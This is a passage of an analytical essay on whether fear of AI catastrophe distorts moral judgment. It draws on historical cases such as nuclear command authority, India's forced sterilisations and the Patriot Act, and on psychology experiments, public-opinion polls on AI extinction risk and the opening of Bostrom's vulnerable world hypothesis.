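By the time Anders gave up on peaceful protest, governments had been acting on the fear of nuclear war for four decades. They had built a system in which one person could start such a war, and had persuaded most countries never to build nuclear weapons. Governments have also acted on fears about population growth and terrorism.

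### One person and the bomb

An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. Cremer and Kemp treat this as a leading example of fear eroding democracy. In their account, a growing stockpile and the threat of sudden war justified giving one person that power. They quote Richard Nixon's boast that he could pick up a telephone and have 70 million people dead in 25 minutes.

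The early history doesn't fit that account very well. On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, told the army's chief of staff that another bomb would be ready to use on Japan in about a week. The chief of staff replied that nobody was to release it without the president's express authority. That same day, Harry Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, traces the president's sole authority to that order. Truman had given no written approval for the first two attacks. He spent the rest of his presidency keeping the weapons away from the armed forces, which never held more than nine complete bombs while he was in office.

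The National Security Council wrote the rule down in September 1948, partly out of fear of attack. The secretary of the army had asked for a clear policy so that nobody would lose time in a sudden attack. But the Soviet Union didn't test a bomb until 1949, and Truman's original order was a response to his own country's atomic bombings. Thomas (2026), in *Alex Wellerstein on the craft of nuclear history*, summarises Wellerstein's case that Truman understood only after the bombing that Hiroshima was a city rather than a military installation, and did not know that a second bomb was coming. A review for the Society for U.S. Intellectual History adds his conclusion that Truman's control helped prevent the use of nuclear weapons. Other historians may resist the interpretive leaps that Wellerstein openly makes, but the order of events is clear enough.

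Fear of a Soviet surprise attack then loosened the president's control over nuclear weapons. In Smithsonian Magazine's *How the Presidency Took Control of America's Nuclear Arsenal*, Wellerstein explains that officials under Dwight Eisenhower worried more about such an attack than about a rogue general. When Eisenhower left office in January 1961, the armed forces held about 90 percent of the weapons, and some commanders had advance permission to use them in certain circumstances. Later presidents had to tighten control again.

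Cremer and Kemp are more convincing about why the arrangement has lasted. A missile fired from Russia can reach the United States in about half an hour, which makes any duty to consult look dangerous. In *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle (2025) goes through the proposed reforms and finds drawbacks to each. If Congress had to approve any first strike, lawyers could argue about what counted as "first" once a war had begun. A second official with a veto might be dead or out of reach during an attack, and one appointed by the president might not be much of a check. Greg Weaver, an expert she interviewed, was not very worried about a president going mad on an ordinary day, but he thought the system offered little protection against one who became erratic during a war.

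In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with the arrangement, but no alternative has won wide agreement. The existing rule has also acquired a constitutional justification. The Congressional Research Service describes the authority as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. According to The President and the Bomb, nobody made that argument until some time after the Truman administration had adopted the policy.

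Nuclear secrecy is a clearer case of a measure outgrowing its purpose. Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* describes how efforts to control the information began when scientists first conceived of the bomb. They had excellent reason, because Germany had its own atomic programme. In 1946 Congress turned the wartime practice into law. Information about making atomic weapons was secret unless officials decided otherwise, and the worst breaches could carry the death penalty. The Soviet Union still tested a close copy of the American bomb in 1949, after the physicist Klaus Fuchs had spied for it inside the Los Alamos laboratory.

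The secrecy rules did keep Americans from learning what their government was doing. In 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official told staff not to release documents about human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. Doctors had injected hospital patients with plutonium, mostly without telling them what it was, and no president apologised until 1995. Hiding the injections certainly did nothing to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and Cremer and Kemp doubt that secrecy in general did much to prevent it. Even now, though, almost nobody wants bomb designs published.

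### War while there was still time

Some Americans and Britons did not share Truman's horror. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, they argued that the United States should attack the Soviet Union, or threaten to, before it could strike back.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell is the most surprising of them, since he had gone to prison in 1918 for campaigning against the First World War. After Hiroshima he expected that once America and the Soviet Union both had atomic bombs, they would fight a war that might end civilisation. He concluded that America should use its monopoly while it lasted to threaten Moscow with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He thought the Soviet government would probably give in. In a private letter of May 1948, he wrote that if it didn't, he expected the Red Army to overrun western Europe, with terrible destruction, but that he still thought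 the war would be worth fighting.

Russell later denied having held such views, but in a 1959 BBC interview he admitted that he had and said he did not repent. He added that you can't threaten unless you are prepared to have your bluff called. Scholars still argue about whether he wanted a war or only the threat of one. The distinction matters less than it might seem, because anyone who sincerely makes a threat accepts some chance of having to carry it out.

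Preventive war also had sympathisers in office. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, gave a speech in favour of starting a war to compel co-operation for peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech. Soon afterwards the air force suspended the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could break up the Soviet atomic sites in a week. In a 1953 memorandum to his secretary of state, President Eisenhower wondered whether "our duty to future generations" might require America to start a war at the most favourable moment. He could have acted on this argument about future people, but a year later he publicly dismissed preventive war.

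Much of what these people feared came true. The Soviet Union got the bomb years before American intelligence expected, had about 40,000 warheads by the mid-1980s, and came close to war with the United States over Cuba in 1962. But these people were wrong that war was inevitable, and badly wrong about what striking first would achieve. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that the planned atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people, would not by itself force a surrender, and would leave Soviet armies able to advance into western Europe.

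Hardly anyone now wishes that the United States had taken this advice. That is partly due to luck, because if the Cuban missile crisis had led to nuclear war, survivors might wish the government had listened to Russell. But in 1948 he had little evidence that his proposal would make the world safer, and it carried a serious risk of causing the kind of war he wanted to prevent.

Russell later dropped his proposal and recommended nearly the opposite, though he was at least as frightened as before. By 1955 both sides had hydrogen bombs, and he and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto urging governments to give up war. Three years later he became president of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament.

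### Eight million sterilisations in a year

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. The fear had some basis. The world had added about a billion people in less than 20 years. India had lost some 3 million people in the Bengal famine of 1943, and it depended on American grain after the monsoon failed in 1965 and 1966. But the forecast was wrong. New varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests, birth rates fell across most of the world, and famine became much less deadly.

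Indira Gandhi's government declared a national Emergency in June 1975, two weeks after a court found her guilty of electoral malpractice. It jailed opponents and censored the press. Controlling population growth became one of the main uses of the new powers, though it was not the reason for the Emergency. In April 1976 the health minister announced that India could not simply wait for education and economic development to bring birth rates down. Officials received sterilisation quotas. Some teachers lost pay if they failed to bring in enough people, and some families could not get a plot of land or a licence without proof of the operation. That November police surrounded Uttawar, a mainly Muslim village south of Delhi, and took men away to be sterilised.

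After the Emergency, an official inquiry under a former chief justice, J.C. Shah, collected the figures.

| Year to March | Target | Sterilisations |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 2.5 million | 2.6 million |
| 1977 | 4.3 million | 8.1 million |

The total had been about 1.4 million in the year before the Emergency. The inquiry also recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations. Nobody knows how many of the people in the table were willing, but some no doubt wanted the operation or the money, since India had been paying volunteers for years.

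Fear of famine was only part of the cause. The prime minister had put herself beyond the reach of the courts, her son Sanjay was pushing the campaign, and local officials wanted to please them both. But fear served as a justification that persuaded people who had nothing to gain from the Gandhis. Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, visited in November 1976 and praised the government's determination.

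Almost everyone now regards the campaign as a serious abuse. Voters voted Gandhi out in March 1977, and in the following year the number of sterilisations fell below a million. The campaign was also a poor way to lower fertility, which was its own goal. Indian women now have about two children each, down from around five in the mid-1970s, but most of that decline came after the coercion ended. Fertility in neighbouring Bangladesh fell at least as far without a forced campaign on that scale.

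### Forty-five days

The attacks of September 11, 2001, killed nearly 3,000 people, and within a week someone had begun mailing letters containing anthrax. Americans had good reason to expect more attacks, since al-Qaeda was planning them and had shown an interest in nuclear and biological weapons. The Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1, and it became law 45 days after September 11.

The Act made it easier for investigators to obtain business records, to search a home and tell the owner later, and to follow a suspect from one telephone to another under a single order. Cremer and Kemp single out a power to hold migrants indefinitely without criminal prosecution, which the government hardly ever used. It locked up 762 foreigners in the investigation after the attacks, but under ordinary immigration law. The Justice Department's inspector general later criticised how long the government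 had held many of them and how guards had treated some.

PRISM, the programme through which the National Security Agency collected data from internet companies, was based on a different surveillance law, which Congress had changed in 2007 and 2008, although Cremer and Kemp also connect it with the Patriot Act. The agency's bulk collection of telephone records is a better example of how the Act was used. From 2006 a secret court accepted the government's argument that the Act's section on "relevant" business records covered the records of nearly every call in the country. Few people knew about the collection, and so few could object, until Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked the court's order in 2013.

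In 2014 an official oversight board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme's records made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the Act had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it.

To keep the Act from becoming permanent by default, Congress had set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005, a kind of safeguard that New Humanist says the European Union's AI Act lacks. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. The section on business records, which had caused a scandal, kept its expiry date, came up for renewal several times, and lapsed in 2020, so the safeguard eventually worked there. People still disagree about the Act as a whole, and the parts that let intelligence officers and criminal investigators share information have many defenders.

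### Alarms that led to treaties

Fear of nuclear war also led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Governments negotiated the treaty in the open, began signing it in 1968, and accepted international inspections under it. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

The treaty was only part of the reason nuclear weapons didn't spread further, because the superpowers also pressured their allies and promised to protect them. It is also unequal, since it lets five states keep their weapons while they pursue disarmament, which they have not achieved. Fear of proliferation also helped George W. Bush and Tony Blair argue for invading Iraq in 2003 over weapons that Iraq no longer had.

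The response to ozone depletion was a clearer success. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As the evidence grew, they agreed to phase them out completely. Every country has now joined the agreement, and scientists expect the hole to close in the 2060s. Cremer and Kemp, though pessimistic about emergency powers, also see a success in weather modification. They think a 1976 convention against its hostile use curtailed further research into it.

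The amount of fear doesn't explain why these efforts went better. People feared nuclear war far more than a thinning ozone layer, and that fear inspired both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the proposals to bomb Russia. Scientific certainty doesn't explain it either, because negotiators finished the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what was causing the ozone hole.

A more promising explanation is that the people burdened by the Montreal rules were able to contest the measures. They were a small number of chemical companies, which had lawyers, lobbyists and several years to develop substitutes. Indian villagers had none of these, and Americans couldn't contest a telephone programme they had never heard of. The treaty was also easy to correct. Some of the gases that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful contributors to global warming, and the parties amended the treaty again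 in 2016 to deal with them.

Ozone depletion was also an easier problem, so the comparison with AI has limits. CFCs had substitutes, and DuPont, the largest producer, stood to gain from selling them. Frontier AI is also made by only a few companies, but they have no harmless substitute to sell.

### Calling it security

Political scientists use the term *securitisation* for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that measures outside normal politics seem legitimate. Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and colleagues in Copenhagen developed the theory in the 1990s. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) explain in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, someone with standing claims that a valued thing, usually the nation, faces a threat to its existence and calls for extraordinary measures, and an audience then accepts or rejects the claim. Calling an issue securitised means that the claim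 has persuaded people, whether or not the danger is real.

The theory fits some cases better than others. Matthews tried to securitise the Soviet bomb in 1950, but his audience, beginning with the president, turned him down. In India, the government had jailed many of the people who might have rejected its attempt.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 texts from government bodies, technical organisations and news outlets to see how Americans talk about AI. Some texts used the language of threat, describing an adversary and great urgency and arguing for exceptional action. Others used the language of risk, describing conditions that might lead to harm and calling for monitoring and regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used the language of risk. Technical organisations tended to describe a danger to humanity as a whole. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend the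 language of risk because they think it supports lasting co-operation. They may be right, but their evidence about how people talk doesn't establish which language produces better policy.

Hobson and Corry (2023) also worry about the language of risk. Their paper, *Existential security*, responds to the political scientist Nathan Sears, who had proposed a policy of that name that would apply the logic of national security to the survival of humanity. They point out that a threat is at least direct, whereas a risk is anything that might make some future harm possible. A government that treats risks as urgently as threats may find no natural place to stop. In the telephone programme, for example, the agency collected the records of millions of people whom nobody suspected, in case some became useful.

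Hobson and Corry also ask who would speak for humanity. There is no world electorate, so the most powerful states and experts would probably decide what humanity needed, and they could pass off their own interests as everyone's. Hobson and Corry regard past violence in the name of humanity and civilisation as a bad track record. They don't reject existential security outright, and they allow that it could bring necessary collective measures. But they say little about how to get such measures without the dangers they describe, and someone who thinks superintelligence may be close will want to know.

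Schmelzle's German essay *Menschheit als Argument* ("Humanity as an Argument", 2020) explains why appeals to human survival are harder to resist than ordinary appeals to security. Security is one value among several, so it can be weighed against the others. During the coronavirus pandemic, for example, moderate critics of Germany's restrictions argued that even the right to life has to be weighed against other rights. But people can present measures that protect humanity's survival as exempt from such weighing, on the ground Mittiga gave for putting safety first. Schmelzle expects such arguments to narrow debate and expand the state's powers.

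He also sees that they can turn against the state. If a government declares an existential danger and then fails to deal with it, citizens may conclude that it has lost its right to rule. He concludes that the appearance of existential risk endangers democracy whether or not the risk is real. This is a thought experiment about where politics might go, and it can't show how likely any of it is. It also doesn't give a reason to keep quiet about a real danger.

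### The stomp reflex

Cremer and Kemp use a blunter term, the "stomp reflex", for governments' use of emergency powers to reassert their authority and shield it from view. They draw on disaster research suggesting that ordinary people seldom panic and that people in power sometimes do. The term fits parts of the response to September 11 quite well, but it fits Truman in August 1945 badly, because he took a power away from the army so as not to use it. In India, the government seized its powers first and later used them to address the population problem.

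Cremer and Kemp cite a statistical study of natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011 as evidence that the reflex makes disasters worse. The researchers scored national constitutions by the emergency powers they give the executive, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property and censoring the press. They then compared the scores with death tolls, controlling for the number of people each disaster affected and for income, population and type of government. Countries whose constitutions granted more powers had more deaths, and the power to suspend rights accounted for most of the pattern.

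The scores measure what constitutions permit, although Cremer and Kemp describe these as provisions that an executive "used". If using the powers caused the deaths, the pattern should be stronger where the government had declared an emergency. The study found no significant difference between cases with and without a declaration, but its estimates are too imprecise to rule that out. Another possibility is that countries with very permissive constitutions tend to be badly governed in other ways, and build weak houses or send help late. The study found no sign that countries facing more disasters had written more permissive constitutions, but that counts against a different explanation, not this one. Still, these figures don't support the claim that sweeping emergency powers save lives.

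Some of the same researchers later studied how often governments break the law in an emergency. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, identified 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, or about 13 percent, and autocracies were more frequent offenders. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that during the pandemic, by contrast, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies. The risk was also higher where constitutions were more permissive, so generous legal powers did not keep governments within the law.

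### How to choose a precedent

The count of 853 declarations helps correct for the bias in the famous cases, which are famous largely because they went wrong. Neither India nor the ozone layer shows how often fear leads to abuse or to a healthy response, since a person looking for an example of either will soon find one. The 13 percent figure doesn't show this either, because a lawful emergency can be cruel. India's president proclaimed the Emergency under the constitution, parliament approved it, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that detainees could not ask a judge to release them.

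The famous cases also leave out most of the occasions when people were too calm. In 2004 American officials rehearsed their response to a powerful hurricane striking New Orleans and identified many of the likely problems. Many of those problems were still unsolved when Hurricane Katrina struck the next year and killed more than a thousand people.

The cases that went wrong failed in different ways. Some were false alarms, and others were bad responses to real dangers. Iraq's weapons were a false alarm. So was the swine flu of 1976, when the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. The vaccine was associated with several hundred cases of a paralysing illness, and the government stopped the programme. That was a harmful mistake, but officials had made a defensible bet on a danger they couldn't rule out. The telephone programme was a bad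 response to a real danger, because terrorists were trying to kill Americans and the records didn't help to stop them.

Ehrlich's forecast was wrong, but India's sterilisation campaign would have been indefensible even if he had been right. A famine in 1976 would have threatened people who were already alive, and preventing births would have done almost nothing to feed them.

These differences affect what we can learn about AI from history. Ehrlich's error is a reason to examine confident predictions of doom closely, but a failed forecast about harvests is very weak evidence about whether companies can control the systems they train. The failure of the telephone programme is harder to dismiss, even for people who fear superintelligence more than al-Qaeda, because the size of the threat had nothing to do with why the programme failed.

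## Experiments and surveys on fear and moral judgment

Psychologists can compare, on a small scale, the judgments people make with and without a particular fear. Historical cases don't allow this, since nobody can rerun India's Emergency without the fear of famine to see whether police would still have surrounded Uttawar. But little of the psychological research concerns AI. Some of the best-known studies of fear and judgment are about electric shocks and terrorism, and it isn't clear how far their results apply to a danger that nobody has experienced.

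### Seven dollars to avoid a shock

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people to choose between imaginary prizes and to put a price on imaginary harms. Most people preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star if they were certain to get whichever they chose. If they had only a 1 percent chance of getting it, most preferred the kiss. In another experiment, people said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or a chance of a short, painful but not dangerous electric shock. These were the median answers:

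| | 1 percent chance | 99 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay much more to avoid the loss as it became more likely, but only $3 more to avoid the shock when it became 99 times as likely. Rottenstreich and Hsee propose that people judge an emotional outcome partly by how the thought of it feels, and the thought of a shock is unpleasant at any probability.

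When the chance was small, people offered seven times as much to avoid the shock as to avoid losing $20. When either was almost certain, they offered only about half as much to avoid the shock as to avoid the loss. Writers usually cite this result as a warning about overreaction, and Sunstein's worry that frightened people neglect probability rests partly on it, but the right-hand column of the table suggests that people can also underreact. If fear of AI works like this, it makes people too alarmed about a tiny risk and too calm about a large one. So even conclusive evidence that fear of AI makes people neglect probability wouldn't show that they are overreacting, unless we also knew roughly how large the risk was.

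The effect could do more damage when people judge remedies. Someone who is barely sensitive to probability may see little difference between a law that halves the chance of catastrophe and one that hardly changes it. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have run an experiment that asks people about extinction risks.

The original participants never risked an actual shock, and later results are mixed. *A shocking experiment* reports a study that used real shocks. Its participants weighted probabilities in much the same way as people in earlier studies who stood to lose money, so the shocks did not make them especially insensitive to probability. In *The Neural Basis of Risky Choice with Affective Outcomes*, probabilities influenced choices about the side effects of medicines much less than choices about money. Neither study tested an outcome that closely resembles a global catastrophe.

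### Threat and anxiety after September 11

People can believe that a danger is serious without feeling very frightened. In *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies*, Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2005) tried to separate the belief from the feeling in telephone interviews with 1,549 American adults between October 2001 and March 2002. To measure perceived threat, they mainly asked how concerned people were about another attack on the country. To measure anxiety, they asked how often people had felt anxious, scared, worried or frightened. The two measures were moderately correlated (0.57), but many more people perceived a serious threat than felt very anxious.

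The table shows the share of respondents who supported each measure and the estimated change in support, in percentage points, when threat or anxiety goes from low to high and everything else stays the same. The estimates are for a politically moderate white man who is otherwise average.

| Measure | Support | High threat | High anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| More military action, even with heavy US casualties | 72% | +21 | −14 |
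| A national identity card | 56% | +24 | +9* |
| Monitoring ordinary people's calls and email | 31% | +16 | +7* |
| Special surveillance of Arabs and Arab Americans | 29% | +23 | +1* |

*Too small to distinguish from chance.

Huddy and colleagues had expected anxious people to oppose military action, because it might provoke more attacks. They also thought anxiety might increase support for surveillance, which most Americans saw as aimed at other people, but found no clear sign that it did. Anxious people also knew less about Afghanistan, Islam and Osama bin Laden, even though they watched slightly more television news.

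If the pattern holds for AI, the people most likely to approve of drastic measures are those who rate the danger highest, and they may be quite calm. A person who supports surveillance because she believes an attack is likely may be wrong about the attack, the surveillance, or both, but her feelings might have little to do with it. In that case, even a bad judgment would not be an example of fear distorting moral judgment.

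I wouldn't lean on the distinction too heavily, though.

 

Asking people how "concerned" they are about an attack probably measures some fear as well as belief. A single round of interviews can't show what caused what, since people who already wanted more surveillance may have been readier to call the threat serious. Some other research has found that anxiety does raise support for protective policies, including undemocratic ones. Terrorists are also an enemy people can be angry with, and anger makes people want to strike back. There is no such enemy yet in the case of misaligned AI, although people could direct their anger at the companies that build it or at a rival country.

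### Values that people won't trade

Fear might also affect moral judgment through sacred values. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied people's refusal to trade off such values. In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator who could pay for a young boy's liver transplant or save the hospital $1 million. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the boy. When he had to choose between the lives of two boys, they thought better of him for taking longer.

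People plausibly hold both human survival and basic rights sacred, so they would probably see giving up rights for survival as like choosing which of two boys to save, and would want their leaders to agonise over it. But if someone describes the same proposal as a choice between human survival and "inconvenience" or "company profits", even asking what would be lost may seem shameful. People who hold rights sacred are somewhat less likely to give them up out of fear, but they will also find it hard to consider a small restriction that might be worthwhile.

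In 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues described peace deals to Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students that required them to give up something, such as land or the right of return. Among participants who considered what they would give up sacred, adding money to the deal increased anger and support for violence, while adding a symbolic sacrifice by the other side reduced both. Nobody has shown that people who fear AI treat survival as sacred in this sense, and the general public mostly doesn't seem to.

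### Numb to large numbers

In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. By those standards, a treatment that saved 9,000 people from the smaller disease would get the money, but one that saved 50,000 from the larger disease would not. Research on moral judgment rarely finds anything closer to a plain mistake, since the rejected treatment would save more people for the same money.

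Emotion doesn't reliably make people more sensitive to scale. In *Music, pandas, and muggers*, Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) distinguish valuing something by calculation from valuing it by feeling, and argue that feeling responds weakly to quantity. People offered more money to save four endangered pandas than one when the pandas were represented as dots, but the number made hardly any difference when they saw cute pictures instead. Jonas and Anders hoped that a vivid picture of catastrophe would help people grasp its size, but these results suggest that it may make people care more without making them much better at distinguishing a million deaths from a billion.

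Extinction also raises the question of whether losing the future matters in addition to the deaths. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about how most people would compare a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the smaller death toll to 80 percent, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying or between 80 percent and everyone dying.

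As Parfit had guessed, only a minority thought the second difference was greater: 23 percent of the British participants and 19 percent of the Americans. The British figure rose to 50 percent when participants were reminded of the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they were told that survivors would have a wonderful future. Schubert and colleagues also recruited people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking and then answered the question without either addition, 24 thought the second difference was greater.

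With 8 billion people alive, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second 1.6 billion, so the majority's answer that the first difference is greater is correct for anyone who counts only deaths. The judgment of the 24 wasn't necessarily distorted either, since they were answering a calm question about value, and members of the general public who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to agree with them. The study is good evidence that worriers and the public start from different moral views, which a careless observer could mistake for an effect of fear.

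*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of complacency. The median American participant put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 5 percent, but thought it would have to reach 30 percent before preventing it became society's very highest priority. A 30 percent chance of extinction amounts to 2.4 billion expected deaths. In a Chinese sample, the medians were 15 and 40 percent.

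How much people say they care about extinction risk depends heavily on how the question is asked. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction by itself, 63 percent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. When another group ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind law and order and just ahead of better transportation.

They then tried to change people's minds. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a danger that would kill everyone in a city of a million. This lowered their median threshold for making extinction prevention the top priority from a 20 percent risk to 9.5 percent, but they were no more willing to put it ahead of healthcare or education. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value lowered people's median estimate of the risk from 12 percent to 5 percent,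 but also left their priorities unchanged.

People may have good reasons for these priorities. They might think that helping those who are suffering now comes first, or doubt that anyone knows how to reduce the risk by much, although 92 percent in one of the samples thought humanity could reduce it at least slightly. Expected value is also only one standard for setting priorities. But someone whose priorities stay the same when the estimates change could give the risk far too much or far too little priority, and would have trouble noticing.

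### Extinction in the headlines

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as bias and misinformation. The largest experiments on fear of AI catastrophe were designed to test this claim, not the effect of fear on moral judgment. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. A control group read nothing, and each of the other participants read five headlines with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits.

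The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the effect was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. People considered these harms more likely than extinction regardless of what they had read.

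So a few headlines can slightly shift beliefs about the danger. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI governance and for a petition on responsible AI, but a calm person might favour these mild responses too. They didn't measure approval of surveillance, violence or lost rights. The survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) didn't either. It covered how large the audience of a Harvard book talk thought the risk was and how much priority they thought it deserved.

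Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) think extinction is a poor subject for a campaign. They argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health raise more concern. If they are right, people usually respond to frightening stories about AI by avoiding them. A few people could still become very frightened, but they would not show up in an average response.

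### What frightened Americans ask for

Fear of AI was common in the United States by the autumn of 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own.

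Survey respondents supported fairly ordinary measures. Quinnipiac University found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found more support for slowing AI than for stopping it. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Bull (2026) reports that 64 percent hold that view.

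Support for restricting superintelligence in particular was already high a year earlier. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building it, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. About 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. A poll by an advocacy group deserves some caution, but the result is in line with later polls.

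These majorities could stem from distrust rather than fear. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which alone could lead a calm person to want outside standards. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to compare the two explanations. People who saw more risk were more likely to support slowing AI and banning some advanced systems, as were people who trusted the government more. Surveys like this can show which attitudes occur together, but not whether fear caused any of them.

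The polls also don't show how many people would accept worse measures, such as letting the police read everyone's messages, because respondents could choose only between slowing AI development and stopping it.

### Is it ever justified to kill an executive?

No published poll seems to have asked whether the danger from AI justifies violence against the people who build it. The closest survey result is about Elon Musk, who owns an AI company. Gript reports that the Network Contagion Research Institute surveyed 1,264 Americans and found that 31 percent thought murdering him would be at least somewhat justified, while 38 percent thought the same about Donald Trump. Writing in City Journal, the institute's researchers concluded that an "assassination culture" had entered the mainstream.

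That figure is very weak evidence about AI. Musk was a divisive political figure, and the institute was studying hostility to him and Trump together. Fox News notes that the survey's respondents were not a random sample of the population. PolitiFact compared polls on political violence in 2026 and found that answers also change with the target and the wording. Sean Westwood and colleagues showed in 2022 that vague questions and inattentive respondents can make support for political violence look much more common than it is. Very few people who tell a pollster that a murder would be justified go on to attempt one.

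### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have made people afraid of AI and then measured whether they became more willing to approve of surveillance, violence or the loss of rights. The central claim that fear of AI distorts moral judgment therefore remains untested.

A good test must separate fear from information. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns participants to three groups. The first reads about AI with no mention of catastrophe. The second reads a dry summary of the evidence, including a 10 percent estimate of the chance of extinction. The third reads the same summary and watches a film about a family in its last hours. The researcher then asks everyone how frightened they feel and how likely they think extinction is. If the second and third groups give similar estimates but the third is more frightened, any difference in which responses to AI risk they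 approve of probably comes from fear.

All three groups would then judge the same measures, which might include judge-supervised inspections of the largest data centres, searches of home computers without a warrant, and an assault on an engineer. Experts in the story would expect the inspections to halve the risk and the other two measures to achieve nothing. If the film raised approval only of the inspections, that would look more like warranted urgency. Higher approval of the searches or the assault would be distortion, because the researcher had already told participants that these wouldn't help. The film might also lower approval of the inspections, if frightened people preferred not to think about the subject.

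Because the experiment states the effects in advance, the answer is partly known, unlike in real disputes about AI. Participants might not believe the stated effects, so the researcher should also ask how much they think each measure would help. If 20 percent of calm participants approved of the home searches, about 1,100 people in each group would give the researcher a good chance of detecting a rise to 25 percent. The three groups would total 3,300 people, only slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their first experiment.

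A film is a weak substitute for years of dread, which no ethics committee would let researchers induce. A study that followed the same people over time would come closer to measuring the effects of lasting fear. Researchers who had surveyed AI company employees and ordinary citizens before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face could have repeated the survey that August to see whether those who had become most afraid had also changed their views on what was permissible.

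## The proposal for universal surveillance

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known argument for watching everyone on Earth. People often cite the paper in AI debates, though it discusses AI very little.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. He thinks humanity has avoided a black ball by luck rather than care.

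Bostrom's main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard it would be to build a bomb. It turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. If it had taken only some glass, some metal and a battery, Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, since other physicists would have found it too. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version of this scenario, governments confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute offenders on the spot, but many cities still burn.

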